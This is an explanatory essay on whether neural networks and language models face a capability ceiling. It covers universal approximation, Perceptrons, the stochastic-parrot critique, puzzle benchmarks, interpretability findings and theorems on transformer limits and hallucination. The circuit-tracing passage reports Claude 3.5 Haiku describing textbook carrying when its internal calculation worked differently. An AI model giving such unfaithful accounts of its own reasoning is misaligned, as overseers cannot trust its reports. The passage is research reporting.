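How far does this go? At the end of the 1980s several mathematicians proved that one hidden layer is enough, in principle, to imitate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The best-known version is by Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*. It concerns networks of the form

$$G(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

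Here *x* is a list of inputs between 0 and 1, *N* is the number of hidden units, and *α*, *w* and *b* are the parameters. The function *σ* can be any continuous function that approaches 0 as its input falls without limit and 1 as its input rises without limit. For any continuous function *f* of these inputs and any margin of error, however small, there is some choice of *N* and the parameters for which *G*(*x*) is within that margin of *f*(*x*) at every *x*.

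With a single input, it is easy to see why. If the weight is very large, *σ* becomes almost a sudden step from 0 to 1. Subtracting a second step slightly further along leaves a narrow block. Enough blocks of the right heights will follow any curve, like a bar chart with very thin bars. Relu networks have the same property, since relu(*z*) − relu(*z* − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and can serve as *σ*.

The theorem leaves two practical questions open, one of which is how large the network must be. Cybenko places no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights, and Hornik (1991) likewise assumes as many hidden units as required. A crude network for 100 yes-or-no inputs, with a hidden unit for each possible combination, would need about 10<sup>30</sup> units. Parity, as we saw, needs only 100 because it has a pattern that a small network can exploit. Nobody can write down the function that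 a good chemist computes, so we can't use the theorem to work out how large a network it would need.

Even when suitable parameters exist, training may not find them. Cybenko's proof assumes that there is a continuous function the network cannot approximate, then derives a contradiction. This shows that suitable parameters exist but not how to find them. Some of his contemporaries gave constructive proofs, but even those start from the function itself, whereas a training program has only examples of it. According to 1Cademy's *Potential Flaws with Universal Approximation Theorem*, the training program may never reach the right parameters, or it may settle on a different function that fits the examples but is wrong elsewhere. The textbook *Deep Learning*, quoted in Scrapbox's *MLP*, warns that the single layer "may be infeasibly large and may fail to learn and generalize correctly".

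The theorem is a good answer to the objection that such simple operations can't represent complicated behaviour, but it is weak evidence that AI will be able to do everything. Sums of sine and cosine waves can also approximate any continuous function, as Cybenko points out, so this property alone doesn't make a system powerful.

The age of a system's mathematics doesn't show what the system can do. A network that can't compute exclusive-or and one that can are both built from multiplication, addition and a comparison, so no one could tell them apart from a list of those operations alone. New mathematics wouldn't guarantee a capable system either.

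People who are worried about AI often answer "it's only linear algebra" with an analogy. *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the phrase to saying that humans are "just biochemistry". The Algorithmic Bridge's *Anna Karenina, a Book Like Any Other* pretends to review Tolstoy's novel as ink on paper. These are fair replies, but they don't show that any particular model is capable, just as being ink on paper doesn't make a book as good as *Anna Karenina*.

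An article from the University of Sydney makes the more specific complaint that a model is "just a static mathematical object" between prompts. That is accurate, but the model is only one component of an agent, which also includes the model's saved notes and a loop that keeps prompting it.

### What *Perceptrons* proved

The most famous mathematical case against neural networks is *Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their target was the Mark I perceptron, a machine by Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University. According to Olazaran, it had a 20-by-20 grid of inputs, 512 intermediate units and 8 outputs. The connections from the grid to the intermediate units were fixed, and training adjusted only the weights in the last layer. Rosenblatt had shown that if any setting of those weights would do a task, his training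 rule would find one in a finite number of steps.

Minsky and Papert studied perceptrons whose intermediate units are each connected to only a small part of the grid. The restriction is reasonable, because a unit connected to every point could do the whole task by itself. They proved that a perceptron can't compute parity unless at least one unit is connected to every point. They also proved that deciding whether a figure is all in one piece takes units connected to more points as the grid grows, with many hundreds of points each on a 100-by-100 grid.

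One of their proofs applies the exclusive-or argument to units that each take input from only a small circle of the image. The proof starts with a long figure in two pieces. A small change at either end makes the figure connected, but making both changes leaves it disconnected. No unit's circle covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the total add together. Each change alone must push the total over the threshold, so both together push it higher still, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

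Rosenblatt's colleague David Block accepted the mathematics but doubted that it mattered. He wrote in 1970 that people can't see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even. The cover of *Perceptrons* showed two patterns, only one of them connected, and it was almost impossible to tell by eye which one. Block saw the single-layer machine as a first step and thought Minsky and Papert had treated it as the final design.

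Minsky and Papert offered little more on networks with more trainable layers than "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. Specialists already knew that extra layers would solve the exclusive-or problem. J. K. Hawkins had said so in a 1961 review, which also said that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers. Bernard Widrow of Stanford, who led another of the main research groups, told Olazaran that he had tried repeatedly without success. He moved to signal processing, where his training rule did very well. By 1990 even cheap modems contained what he called a neural net with one neuron.

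Many readers thought Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* had shown that neural networks in general were a dead end. Papert complained in 1988 that the field had treated it as proof that "neural nets were universally bad". Minsky was less apologetic in 1981, when he said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book and that it "put a stop to those".

### Did the book end the funding?

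*The Perceptron*, an article from the Indian Institute of Science, gives the popular account, in which the critique triggered the first AI winter, a long hiatus in neural network research, and reduced funding for that research.

The dates in Olazaran's account don't fit this well. Widrow's group had run into trouble by 1965 or 1966. A third group, at the Stanford Research Institute, gave up at about the same time, as its money ran out and its results became harder to improve. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main sponsor, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before the book came out. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which had far more to spend, preferred the rival approach of programming computers with symbols and rules. A Cornell colleague blamed the loss of Rosenblatt's remaining grants on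 the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 defence budget, which required military research money to go to work of direct military use. Rosenblatt was still working on a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak when he died in a boating accident in 1971.

Olazaran concludes that Minsky and Papert's book completed a decline in neural network research that was already well advanced. As a sociologist, he puts a lot of weight on who had allies and money, perhaps too much, since his own interviews show able engineers leaving because they couldn't train the networks. But the book probably did make it harder for the field to recover. Stephen Grossberg, who kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, recalled the dampening effect of Minsky and Papert's hostility.

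The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that there was an AI winter in the 1970s. His *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that membership of the main American special interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. That growth is hard to reconcile with a general collapse. It doesn't contradict Olazaran, though, because the field that grew was mostly symbolic AI, and neural network research could shrink to almost nothing within it.

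The judgement that multi-layer networks were sterile was wrong. In the 1980s researchers popularised backpropagation, a way to train every layer. It replaces the sudden threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. It then uses the chain rule to work backwards from the error to each weight. The chain rule dates from the seventeenth century, but Widrow and Rosenblatt had not found this way to apply it.

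### A better argument for a ceiling

The history partly supports the sceptics. The engineers who left the field in the mid-1960s were right that their method had stalled. It had hit a ceiling because of the way the networks learned, and the field took about twenty years to recover.

A sceptic today can make the same sort of claim without relying on the age of the mathematics. A transformer trained on text and then by reinforcement learning, for example, may stop improving because training can't find better parameters or rewards the wrong thing, because suitable data runs out, or because each further gain costs more than anyone will pay. Transformers may also be unable to do certain computations, however well they are trained. The computer scientist Cal Newport says in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that scaling language models won't be nearly enough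 and that superintelligence, if it is possible, is many key innovations away. A ceiling like this would apply to one method, and might last only until somebody made another discovery as important as backpropagation.

Training improves a system at an objective that people supply, and *AI and the doomsday scenario* asks what the loss function would be for discovering evolution or quantum mechanics. Before Kepler, astronomers predicted the planets' positions by adding circles upon circles. The essay argues that a computer using the same method could have made those predictions extremely accurate without ever arriving at Kepler's laws or Newton's gravity.

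One reply is that natural selection didn't select for the ability to discover gravity either. It favoured animals that left more offspring, and it still produced humans who could do physics, including Newton. This shows that a crude objective can produce a general ability, but evolution ran for hundreds of millions of years across a whole planet, so it is weak evidence about what training on text will produce. Neither side can settle the question without looking at what trained systems do.

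The age of the mathematics can't show whether a method is near its ceiling, because it hardly varies from one model to the next. GPT-3 and GPT-6 rely on the same calculus, but their abilities are very different. A sceptic needs evidence about the method itself, such as scores that level off as developers add computation, kinds of problem on which more training makes no difference, or an estimate of how much useful data is left and what the next improvement will cost.

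## Is a language model only repeating its training text?

The training text is one possible ceiling on what a language model can do. If a model can only rearrange what people have written, a bigger one will do so more smoothly, but it still won't be able to solve problems that nobody has written about. People who hold this view often call the models parrots.

The reasoning behind the insult is older than ChatGPT. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), a paper on natural language understanding, explains it with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, chat over an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

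The octopus can manage small talk, because its replies only need to be coherent. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus, which has never come across a coconut or a rope, can still get away with replying "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear chases the islander and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help her. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

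Bender and Koller define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate. They argue that training text contains only form, so a system trained only on text has no way to learn that relation. They make the same point about the programming language Java, saying that a model could train on all the Java code on GitHub without encountering what any of those programs does when it runs.

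A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. ("Stochastic" means random.) Much of the paper is about other problems, such as the energy that training uses and the prejudices in text from the internet, but people remember it for the phrase "stochastic parrot".

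### Understanding and new problems

The word "parrot" covers two claims about language models, that they don't understand or mean anything and that they can't solve problems unlike those in their training data. Only the second bears on whether current methods have a ceiling. A chess program can beat every human player without meaning anything by its moves, and a program could break into a bank's computers without understanding anything about banks.

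Bender and Koller linked the two claims by predicting that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because it couldn't connect its words to the world. Experiments can check that prediction, even if no test score could refute their definition of meaning.

The octopus is a poor comparison for a current model, though. It had overheard only two people's evening chat, whereas text from the web includes advice on dealing with bears. Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems that train only on predicting text. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which automatic tests give a model feedback on what its code does when it runs. The Java example left out that information, but such tests work only for code and other things that a computer can check. No comparable test teaches a model about physical objects such as coconuts, although many models now train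 on pictures too.

A language model could produce new ideas by recombining old text, just as mathematicians prove new theorems using old mathematics. Its limits depend on which combinations it can find, and experiments are needed to test that.

### School arithmetic with different numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, tested whether models had learned to do school arithmetic or only to recognise particular questions. For *GSM-Symbolic*, they took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 word problems for schoolchildren. They turned each question into a template so that a program could change the names and numbers without changing the reasoning. They then generated 50 versions of each question, for a total of 5,000.

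Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. The most likely explanation is that some of the original questions were in the training data. But the drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, so this part of the experiment is evidence of memorisation mainly in the weaker models.

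A result that is harder to dismiss came when Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one question, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Such clauses cut accuracy by up to 65%, and the researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. School exercises rarely contain irrelevant numbers, so a model could easily learn to use every number it is given. This is the kind of shallow learning that sceptics allege, but it would be a ceiling only if better models kept making the same mistake.

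A repeat of this test on the models of 2026 is hard to find. The closest is *BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense questions with a category for irrelevant details. On that category, GPT-4o Mini, from 2024, got 40% right and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 93%. The hardest categories include questions that depend on an unstated physical fact, where scores ranged from 0% for GPT-4o Mini to 73% for Claude Opus 4.6. But on questions involving negations and exceptions, GPT-4o Mini did best, with 73%, and the newer GPT-5.4 did worst, with 47%. All these percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably rests on about fifteen answers, and small differences between models mean little. Still, developers seem to have largely fixed the older models' weakness with irrelevant details.

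### Apple's puzzles

Several of the same Apple researchers then ran a harder test in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave four puzzles of adjustable size to reasoning models, which developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, using a third to hold disks temporarily. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers along a line and restacking blocks.

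As the puzzles grew, the accuracy of every reasoning model tested fell to nearly zero. Their chains of thought grew longer at first, then shorter as the models neared the size at which they failed, even though they had plenty of room to write more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle.

The best evidence for the view that language models only repeat their training text is a comparison between two puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web and that the models had therefore seen few examples.

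Replies came within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment credited mostly to the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Nobody can get six or more pairs across with a boat for three, and the Apple researchers had marked the models down for failing. Lawsen also argued that the models were running into real or supposed limits on answer length. At about ten tokens a move, a 64,000-token limit allows a Tower of Hanoi solution with 12 or 13 disks. But Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine, so the limit can't have stopped them. Lawsen suggests that they cut their answers short unnecessarily, and one model did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

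When Lawsen asked several models for a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of 32,767 moves, they nearly always got it right. The trial was small, and it is weak evidence about how models handle new problems. The puzzle is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so a model that only repeated its training text could also produce the program.

Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion for two reasons. The models had failed on River Crossing with three or more pairs, and on Hanoi with eight disks the models typically made their first illegal move after about 40 of the 255 moves, too early for length limits to explain the mistake.

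In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, an independent group (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, so that no answer had to be long, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often got stuck in loops. The River Crossing results were very different once every puzzle had a solution. The model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. So difficulty didn't depend simply on the size of the puzzle or the number of steps in the answer.

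### Collapse or accumulated error?

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a less dramatic explanation for the failures on long, repetitive tasks. A transformer has to pick out the few relevant tokens at each step from a great many similar ones, and it does this slightly imprecisely. The imprecision builds up with the length of the task, and the output goes wrong once it passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy *a* depends on the length of the task, *c*, and two other numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

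$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 0.0001 and *c* is the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi. The formula then gives almost 100% accuracy with five disks, 92% with six, 46% with seven, 14% with eight and 4% with nine. The noise rate stays the same, but each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so accuracy drops steeply enough to look like a collapse on a graph.

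They tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted most results closely, deviated in some cases and failed completely in one. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models, but the data are public. The formula alone doesn't explain why the chains of thought got shorter on the harder puzzles.

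If Raju and Netrapalli are right, the collapse came from poor reliability, which can improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already markedly better than the other two models. A sceptic can fairly answer that a system that loses its place in long tasks is limited, and that a person with real disks and a known rule doesn't lose their place at move 40. But the Tower of Hanoi is a familiar puzzle with a famous solution, so failing at long versions of it isn't evidence that a model fails at unfamiliar problems. *LEAD* (2026) treats the same puzzles as tests of execution only. It includes the best strategy in its prompts and records separately whether the model chose the wrong move or lost track of where the pieces were.

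### Kepler without Newton

The essay *AI and the doomsday scenario* argued that a computer could predict the planets' positions without discovering Newton's law of gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues at Harvard and MIT had already run a similar experiment. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), they trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the simulated orbits of ten million solar systems. Given a list of positions, the model had to predict the next one. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect.

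Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

If the network had learned something equivalent, a little further training on examples of the force should have enabled it to predict the rest, but its predictions were poor. The researchers then took the network's predictions for five different samples of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit each set. The program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One included only a single mass and left out distance. When the researchers ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

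A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, which could have made the task impossible. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the network two correct forces from each test orbit, so it only had to work out the distance. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the network failed again.

The sceptic has a point here. The transformer trained on ten million examples and its predictions were nearly perfect, yet it did not learn the deeper law. More examples of the same kind would probably not have helped, because training had almost no error left to correct. However, the experiment tested only one design and one training objective. Earlier researchers had recovered the law of gravity from orbits with a different kind of network that had Newton's laws of motion built into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed, and argues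 that the assumptions in a network's design guide what sort of model of the world it learns. Someone has to choose those assumptions, so the network gets help that Newton did not have.

Vafa and colleagues also tried three large language models: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from an orbit, with the size of the force for ten of them, and had to predict it for the rest. Most of the answers were poor, although all three models can state Newton's law. The prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and never mentioned force, so the models had to recognise the law without a hint. The trial covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now more than a year old.

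### What goes on inside

Testing a model's answers doesn't always reveal whether it memorised or calculated them, so some researchers look at the numbers inside the network. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of the board game Othello. The transcripts listed each move as the name of a square and included neither the board nor the rules. The network learned to propose legal moves almost every time.

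Li's group then trained a probe, a small separate program that could largely read the state of the board from the network's internal numbers. The probe might have been working out the board itself rather than finding it in the network, so they also changed the internal numbers until the probe read a different board. The network's proposed moves changed to ones that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that could never arise in a legal game, and so could not have been in the training data. This is good evidence that the network was using something like a board to choose its moves.

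The board inside such a network seems to be imperfect. Vafa and colleagues trained similar networks on Othello and found that they tended to treat two different boards as the same if both allowed the same next moves. Other researchers described the inner workings of an Othello network as a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of partial rules. Even so, learning to predict moves helped the networks with new tasks. When Vafa's group trained a transformer to say which colour had more pieces on the board, it was right 95.6% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves and 75.4% if it had not. This suggests that predicting moves had taught it more than which moves are legal.

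Othello-GPT is tiny and plays one game. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic sold at the time. They built a more readable approximation of the model and used it to find patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular ideas. They then strengthened or suppressed those patterns in the original model to see what changed.

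In one test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The pattern for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which then ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed the pattern, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Although the model outputs one token at a time, it had in effect chosen the rhyme in advance.

To add 36 and 59, the model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the total, and the other worked out that the last digit must be 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as a school textbook would. Its explanation resembled repeated training text, while its calculation did not. Emmanuel Ameisen, a member of the team, discusses the general problem that a model's written explanation isn't always a faithful account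 of how it reached its answer in TWIML AI's *Exploring the “Biology” of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen*.

These results are evidence against the idea that a model simply looks up its answers, but they have serious limits. Anthropic acknowledges that even on short, simple prompts the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what the researchers see may be a product of their tools. It takes a person several hours to understand how the model processes a prompt of a few dozen words. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its models looking clever. Anyone can examine an open model, however. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta has made available for download. The mechanism represents numbers as positions around circles, which suits questions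 such as which month comes six months after August.

A mechanism that adds can handle pairs of numbers that never appeared together in the training text. This is only modestly novel, because addition itself appears constantly in that text. Models can also do only a modest amount of calculation internally. *Think Fast* (2026) tested models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and found that the best could reliably follow chains of only five or six linked facts. For longer chains, they need to write down intermediate results.

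### How would anyone know that a problem is new?

A researcher has to know what the training data contain to say that a problem is outside them. The people who trained the Othello and orbit networks had every example, so they could say exactly what was new. But those networks never trained on ordinary text, and the failure of a 109-million-parameter network that has seen only coordinates may not carry over to a language model more than a thousand times its size. Outsiders can test the large commercial models that people are arguing about, but they can't inspect the training data and can only guess which puzzles were in it.

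Problems can also be new to different degrees. Changing the numbers in a school exercise doesn't change the method, so a good score shows only that the model hasn't memorised the answer. Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi requires more steps of the same method. Working out a force from a list of positions requires an idea that the training never rewarded, and is the closest of these tests to a scientist's work. Of the evidence for the parrot view, the failures on this last test best support the ceiling claim, though they come from 2025 models and from a small network whose design may have been at fault.

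Proving a theorem that nobody had proved before would be a clearer test, because the complete proof couldn't have been in the training text. The proof might only recombine known techniques, but so do most proofs by mathematicians.

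## What do the proofs of AI's limits show?

A proof could settle whether current methods have a ceiling more firmly than any experiment, because a better model may pass a test that older ones failed, but training can't overcome a proven limit. Several researchers have published proofs about what AI can't do, and most of the mathematics is sound. But a theorem applies only to systems that fit its definitions, and the definitions often leave out something that real systems have.

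If a proof of AI's limits also applies to people, it can't show that machines will stay below human ability. It may not hold for a model that can write a long chain of thought and use tools. Even if it does, a limit far above what models do today doesn't support the claim that progress is about to stop.

### One pass through the network

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 2, then 4 and 5. The ball goes to position 3, stays there, moves to 4, stays there, and ends at 5. Each swap is easy to follow, but only if you know where the ball was before it.

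A transformer that has to answer immediately sends the whole list through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes every token at the same time. A longer list therefore adds parallel work without adding sequential steps.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) formalizes this intuition by proving that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. These are problems that can be solved by circuits of threshold gates, which take any number of yes-or-no inputs and test whether at least, or at most, a set number of them are yes. The circuits must have the same number of layers however long the input is, and the number of gates must grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. (A simple program must also be able to write out the circuit for each length.) The parity network described earlier, which needs one hidden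 layer for any number of inputs, is a circuit of this kind. Such circuits can also multiply and sort numbers, so the class is wider than it may sound.

The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, with the number of bits in each proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. That assumption is fairly realistic, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proves the same limit for precision far higher than is used in practice.

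Most theorists believe that tracking swaps lies outside TC<sup>0</sup>, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) report in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that it is still unknown whether TC<sup>0</sup> contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the input's length. If it does, Merrill and Sabharwal's limit excludes very little.

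A quicker way to track swaps is to combine the first with the second into a single rearrangement of the five cups, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time. This halves the list, and repeating it for 20 rounds reduces a million swaps to one rearrangement. Longer lists need more rounds, so no fixed number of layers can handle every list this way, but a network with enough layers for 20 rounds could in principle handle a million swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their limit applies only to long enough inputs, and that a transformer may easily solve the same problems on short ones.

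Trained networks can fall well short of what the theorem allows. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested transformers on combining rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, their accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than picking one of five answers at random.

Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that this weakness comes with the design's main advantage, parallel processing of tokens, which lets developers train transformers on enormous amounts of text. Any equally parallel design will probably have similar limits, and they call this a potential weakness of scaling in general. It is a good reason to doubt that extra parameters alone will let a model solve long sequential problems in one pass.

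### Writing out the steps

The limit changes once the model can write down where the ball is after each swap. To work out the next position, it needs only the last position and the next swap. The 2022 proof excludes models that read their own output, and a year later Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what those models can do:

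$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}\left(t(n)^2+n^2\right)$$

Here *n* is the length of the input and *t*(*n*) is the number of tokens the model writes before answering. The middle term is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many tokens. The left term is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about *t*(*n*) steps. A Turing machine is the standard idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The right term is the set of problems it can solve in about *t*(*n*)<sup>2</sup> + *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

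If the chain of thought grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, *n*, it adds little to what a transformer can compute. If it is about as long as the input, the transformer can track swaps. With about *n*<sup>2</sup> tokens, it can work out whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. If the chain can be as long as any fixed power of *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time.

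In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, with one token for each step. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved along the tape. The transformer adds up the moves so far to get the machine's current position, then finds the symbol there by retrieving what the machine wrote the last time it was at that position.

This construction uses a slightly idealised transformer, but Kolaitis and Sengupta report a newer result that transformers with the standard form of attention can imitate any Turing machine if their chain of thought has no length limit. Like the universal approximation theorem, these results show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Real models also make small errors that build up over long tasks.

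The amount of computation required is a more serious problem. For an input of 10,000 tokens, *n*<sup>2</sup> is 100 million, while Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of how much text a real model can handle at once. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves think running a large transformer for polynomially many steps is probably impractical. A model with tools can use less computation by writing a short program that tracks the swaps and having an ordinary computer run it. Some designs also add sequential steps by running the same layers repeatedly, without writing any words. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), such designs can do whatever a deterministic chain of thought can do in the same number of steps.

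People have a similar limitation. Nobody can glance at a list of fifty swaps and name the ball's final position, but most people could work it out by following the swaps with a finger. The one-pass limit helps explain why reasoning models write so much before they answer, but it is poor evidence of a ceiling on what they can do once they have written out their steps.

### Must a language model hallucinate?

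Hallucination is the industry's word for false output that a model presents as fact. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proved that any language model people use to answer every kind of question will sometimes hallucinate.

They represent the truth as a function that gives one correct answer to every possible question, and they require only that a computer could calculate it. Now list all the models, at every stage of their training, and all the questions. Suppose for simplicity that every answer is yes or no:

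| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

The bottom row gives the opposite of each bold answer on the diagonal, so Model 1 is wrong about Question 1, Model 2 about Question 2, and so on. If a question can have more than two answers, the truth can differ from several models at once, and a similar construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions.

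The proof holds for any design and any amount of training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates it in that general form and identifies a necessary premise, that one can define the truth outside the set of models on the list. Xu and colleagues constructed the truth to contradict those models. The proof does not show that the facts of chemistry or tax law contradict every model in this way. If a computer could in principle imitate how a human expert answers, one could also add the expert to the list, and the expert would be wrong about something too.

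A model could also be wrong about infinitely many questions without any user ever noticing, for instance if it were right about every question of up to a billion characters and wrong about all the longer ones. The reply *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) distinguishes in its title between whether errors occur and how often. Web Directions, which offers training to software professionals, argues that people can learn almost nothing from such a theorem about how often real models hallucinate. Xu and colleagues accept that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that can get information from outside its training examples, such as from a database, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

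Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use that last point to reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Anyone could build a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It would be of little use, but it would never hallucinate. Three of the four researchers work for OpenAI, which benefits if customers believe hallucination is fixable, but readers can check this example without trusting the company.

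Their own theorem is about base models, which have learned only to predict text. It compares producing true statements with the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones in an even mixture:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The left side is the share of the model's output that is false, and err<sub>sort</sub> is how often the model would sort a statement wrongly. *V* and *E* are the sets of valid and false statements. The last term, *δ*, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and training to predict text pushes it towards zero. The fraction is tiny for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates. If nothing in the training text distinguishes someone's real birthday from the other dates, the model can sort them no better than a coin toss would, and nearly all the dates it gives will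 be wrong.

The theorem also implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Further training can teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, and Kalai and colleagues argue that models often fail to do so partly because of how benchmarks are scored. On nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, "I don't know" earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. They suggest giving 1 point for a right answer and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong one, where *t* is a level of confidence stated in the question. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only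 if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Some school exams have used similar penalties to discourage students from guessing.

Newer proofs depend just as heavily on their definitions. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier version of this theory, from 2024, that has no concept of truth. Under its definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that aren't in Wikipedia, so a correct new theorem would count as a hallucination. A proof that models must hallucinate in this sense would count against calling them parrots, because it would mean that they must produce something new.

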